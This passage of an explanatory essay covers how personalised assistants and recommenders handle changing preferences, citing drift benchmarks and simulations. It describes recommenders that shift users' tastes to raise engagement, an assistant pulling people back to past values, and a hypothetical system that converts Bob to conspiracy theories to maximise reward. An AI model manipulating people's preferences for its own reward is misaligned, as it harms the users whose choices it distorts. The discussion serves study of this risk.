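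None of this stops a strong, well-measured preference from outweighing accuracy. Suppose Ana's reward model gives 2.0 to a reply that confirms her false health claim and 0.5 to an accurate one. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for inaccuracy still leaves the false reply ahead, at 1.0 to 0.5. A fixed limit on inaccuracy would remove the false reply before the system compares personal scores. Ana's preferences could still decide the length, tone and examples of the accurate reply.

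Cai and colleagues propose something similar for safety, either as constraints that apply to every user or as a shared safety model that filters replies. They did not measure its effect. Such a filter can block only replies it classifies as false or unsafe, and someone has to decide which questions have a correct answer and which are a matter of taste.

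## What happens when the person changes, or the system changes the person?

A long history makes an estimate of a person's tastes more precise only while those tastes stay the same. When they change, which engineers call preference drift, the older choices become misleading.

Suppose a model estimates how much Ana likes long replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging over her past choices. For her first 90 choices the true value is 0. Then she starts a job that requires detailed answers, and the value jumps to 1. Ten choices later, the average is only 0.10, so the model still treats her as someone who dislikes long replies. She would have to make another 80 choices before the average reached 0.5.

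A moving average forgets old choices gradually. After each choice, it moves a fixed part of the way towards the new evidence:

new estimate = (1 − rate) × old estimate + rate × latest choice

With a rate of 0.1, the estimate after ten choices is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. But the moving average is less precise in the long run than a plain average. If each choice is a noisy sign of what Ana likes, a plain average of 100 choices has 1 per cent of the variance of a single choice. The moving average levels off at rate / (2 − rate), or about 5 per cent, however long she uses the assistant, which is the same as a plain average of only 19 choices.

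| Estimate | Value ten choices after the change | Variance, as a share of one choice's |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 100 choices | 0.10 | 1% |
| Moving average, rate 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.6% |
| Moving average, rate 0.1 | 0.65 | 5.3% |
| Moving average, rate 0.3 | 0.97 | 17.6% |

The best rate depends on how noisy the choices are and how often people change.

### How often do people change?

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants described something new they planned to do, named six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. For 17.5 per cent of the 470 planned events that had happened or were under way, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of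 two points, the share was 46 per cent.

Some of this movement is probably noise. The analysis leaves out events that participants postponed or cancelled, which could have shown how much ratings move when the event doesn't happen. Participants also picked the preferences they expected to change. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

Jiang and colleagues traced 1,554 interests through the social media records behind PersonaMem-v3. Users kept returning to 77 per cent of these interests, while 13 per cent faded. But each user combines events from several people, so an interest may seem to fade because the later events belong to somebody else.

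General wishes seem steadier, since 92 per cent of PRISM-X participants still endorsed the instructions they had written for an AI two years earlier. Their behaviour may still have changed. For example, a new parent may still want thorough answers in general but choose the shortest one at three in the morning.

Whether a person's preferences have changed doesn't show whether their values have. Ana could keep the same instruction for years while her reasons for it changed, just as Ben and Clara could cycle to work for different reasons. A preference can also change while the value behind it stays the same. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, though she may have cared about making good decisions all along.

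### Changes that nobody announces

Faster updating helps only once the person has made some new choices. Before that, the only sign of a change may be an event, such as the promotion. Li and colleagues tested whether language models can correctly infer a person's current preferences from such events. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, who mentioned life events without saying how their preferences had changed. The model then chose among five replies. When a preference had changed, one of the replies usually suited the old preference.

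The main test covered 25 models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 per cent of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly lower for changed preferences (25 per cent) than for unchanged ones (28 per cent), so the models got most questions wrong even when the preference had not changed. When they chose wrongly on a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

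A smaller test of two newer models isolates the problem better. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 27 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent even when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding those conversations was evidently not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised the scores to 49 and 69 per cent.

However, an event doesn't always imply one particular preference. A new chief executive might want more Socratic questioning than ever. When three people read about the event and the old preference, a majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases, and all three did so in 42. In those 42 cases, Argon scored 76 per cent with the full history but Astra scored only 33 per cent, so ambiguity explains some of the errors but not all.

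Memory systems that search for text resembling the question are poorly suited to this task, because a conversation about a diagnosis doesn't resemble a question about restaurants. One standard search method found the conversation about the event for 18.5 per cent of questions, while picking at random would have found it for 22.1 per cent.

A summary that the system keeps revising can work better than retrieving old records. As one user's diet changed in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the system crossed spicy food and pork out of her summary and added Cantonese dishes. The assistant with this summary did better over her 20 tasks than one that retrieved old records. But a summary can include only the changes that the model detects. When Astra and Argon wrote their own notes for the *HorizonBench* questions, with instructions to record any changed preference, their scores fell to 21.5 and 42 per cent.

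### When the system chooses what the person sees

In all these cases, something outside the system changed the person. But a recommender also affects its own training data. It uses past choices to decide what to show, the person chooses from that selection, and the system trains on the new choices.

This loop can narrow the record even if the person doesn't change. Suppose Ana likes cooking and gardening videos equally and clicks on half of everything she sees. By chance, her feed starts with 60 per cent cooking, so 60 per cent of her clicks are on cooking. If the system favours the subject with more clicks, say by dividing each new feed in proportion to the square of each subject's clicks, the share of cooking rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. Dividing each subject's clicks by the number of videos shown on it would reveal that she likes both equally.

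Ana's taste may also move towards what she sees, which is known as an induced preference shift. The two effects are hard to tell apart, because either way the record contains more and more cooking.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier research on such effects into studies that analyse existing logs, studies that intervene with real users, and studies that simulate users with hand-written rules. One of its examples of simulation is a 2018 study by Chaney and colleagues of how the feedback "increases homogeneity and decreases utility", in the words of its title. Carroll and colleagues wrote that, despite the studies of real users, nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause undesirable shifts in practice.

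Their own results also come entirely from simulation. The simulated users start with similar tastes and gradually adopt ones that are easier to satisfy with the content they expect to see. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. One recommender maximises immediate engagement, a second uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole period, and a third does the same with a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

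The penalty compares users' preferences with two baselines, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call the second baseline "natural" preference shifts. The table shows how well the chosen items satisfied each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
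| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it drove most users into one small region of taste, and its selections were worthless by the standards of their original tastes. The recommender for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent the problem.

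The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is more than the slight loss Carroll and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from shifting preferences. The simulation shows that the danger is possible and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how large the effect is on any real platform.

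A company could not calculate such a penalty directly, because it cannot observe its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model to infer preferences from simulated users' past choices and predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. A recommender trained on these predictions avoided the shifts almost as well. But the method must assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, such as the logistic rule in the Bradley-Terry model.

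### Assistants that hold people to their past

A personal assistant could have the opposite effect and keep people as they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. It is fairly well established that AI can change people's views. They cite a randomised experiment in which people's opinions on policy shifted after they wrote with an opinionated language model, and another in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months.

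The model represents a person's values as a point V. The values that would serve the person best in current conditions are another point, E, which moves steadily as society changes. The assistant estimates the person's values as M, which it updates at rate λ using the moving average from Ana's example. At each step, V moves towards E at learning rate w, but the assistant pulls it back towards M with strength α. The full simulations add the influence of friends and random exploration.

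In the long run, the person trails behind E by a constant distance. Measured in steps of social change, it is

lag = (1 / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With w = 0.05, the default in the simulations, the lags are:

| Assistant's influence α | Assistant's updating rate λ | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

According to the theorem, total error always rises with α. Total error combines the squared lags of the person and the assistant, weighted by how often the person delegates tasks to the assistant. Delegation depends only on the gap between V and M, which is 1/λ steps whatever the value of α. As α rises, the weights therefore stay the same while both lags grow. Because delegation depends only on this gap, people also keep relying on an assistant that matches them well, even when both have fallen far behind.

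Tomašev and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing the harm of learning only from past preferences, because such an assistant gives no weight to the person's future self. The theorem doesn't show that much. With α = 0 the assistant still learns only from the past, yet the person adapts as fast as they would alone. The harm comes from the assistant's influence on the person's values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they concede that one could also see it as a kind of AI influence.

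The result also depends on movement towards E always being right. If society were drifting towards cruelty, the same pull would protect people, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant in the model can only hold people back, because it cannot help them understand new conditions.

The proposed remedy is faster updating. As λ grows, the person's lag shrinks towards the 20 steps they would have without an assistant. In the simulations, recovery from a sudden social change was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues also tried weakening the assistant's influence whenever the person was far from E. This alone left M stuck at the old values, and M later pulled the person back towards them, so the updating rate had to rise as well.

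Faster updating looks better here than it would in practice, because the simulated assistant observes the person's values directly. A real assistant would have to infer them from noisy choices, so the drawback shown in the first table of this section would apply. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate. Nobody can measure a real person's distance from E either, so an assistant would need some indirect sign of when to loosen its hold.

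### Which changes are legitimate?

In real life people disagree about how they ought to change, so designers need another way to decide which changes a system may cause. The penalty in the 2022 simulation is based on how far the system moves people's tastes from a baseline, which is an estimate of how those tastes would have developed without it. Designers can therefore use the penalty without knowing which tastes are good. But nobody observes how people would have changed without the system, and a feed of random videos is a strange substitute for life without a recommender. The penalty also counts welcome changes as harm, although people use tutors and therapists in order to change.

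Ashton and Franklin object to the baseline for this reason in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would be helping him, whereas someone content to dislike mushrooms might resent the same change, even though the distance from a baseline would be equal in both cases.

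People also care about how they change, and may welcome learning but not manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them and ask whether they agree. They argue that meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, are relatively stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy.

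A system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they want to want. Ashton and Franklin admit this difficulty and leave open how easy such a change would be.

Tomašev and colleagues summarise the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view, which gives weight to a person's past, present and expected future selves. Someone who trains for a career is choosing partly for an older self with different values, who will have to live with the result. An assistant that follows only recorded preferences ignores that older self's values.

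However, the assistant may influence who the future self becomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it makes him value each further one at +100. If Bob judges each round by his standards at the time, three rounds add up to +100, so a system that maximises this total would convert him. Asking him afterwards wouldn't help, because he would say that he wants to continue. Even a preference that someone endorses for years may therefore have come from the system.

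Relying only on the present self can go wrong too. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his present ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often kept the assistant from acting. The most cautious rule allows a course of action only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case no action meets that test.

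They also point out that the same scores can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob's assistant offered him music lessons, which he found tedious at first and later loved. Most people would want the assistant to go ahead, but a rule based only on how satisfied each self would be can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. Designers would also have to consider what the change consists of, and whether Bob understood and agreed to it beforehand.
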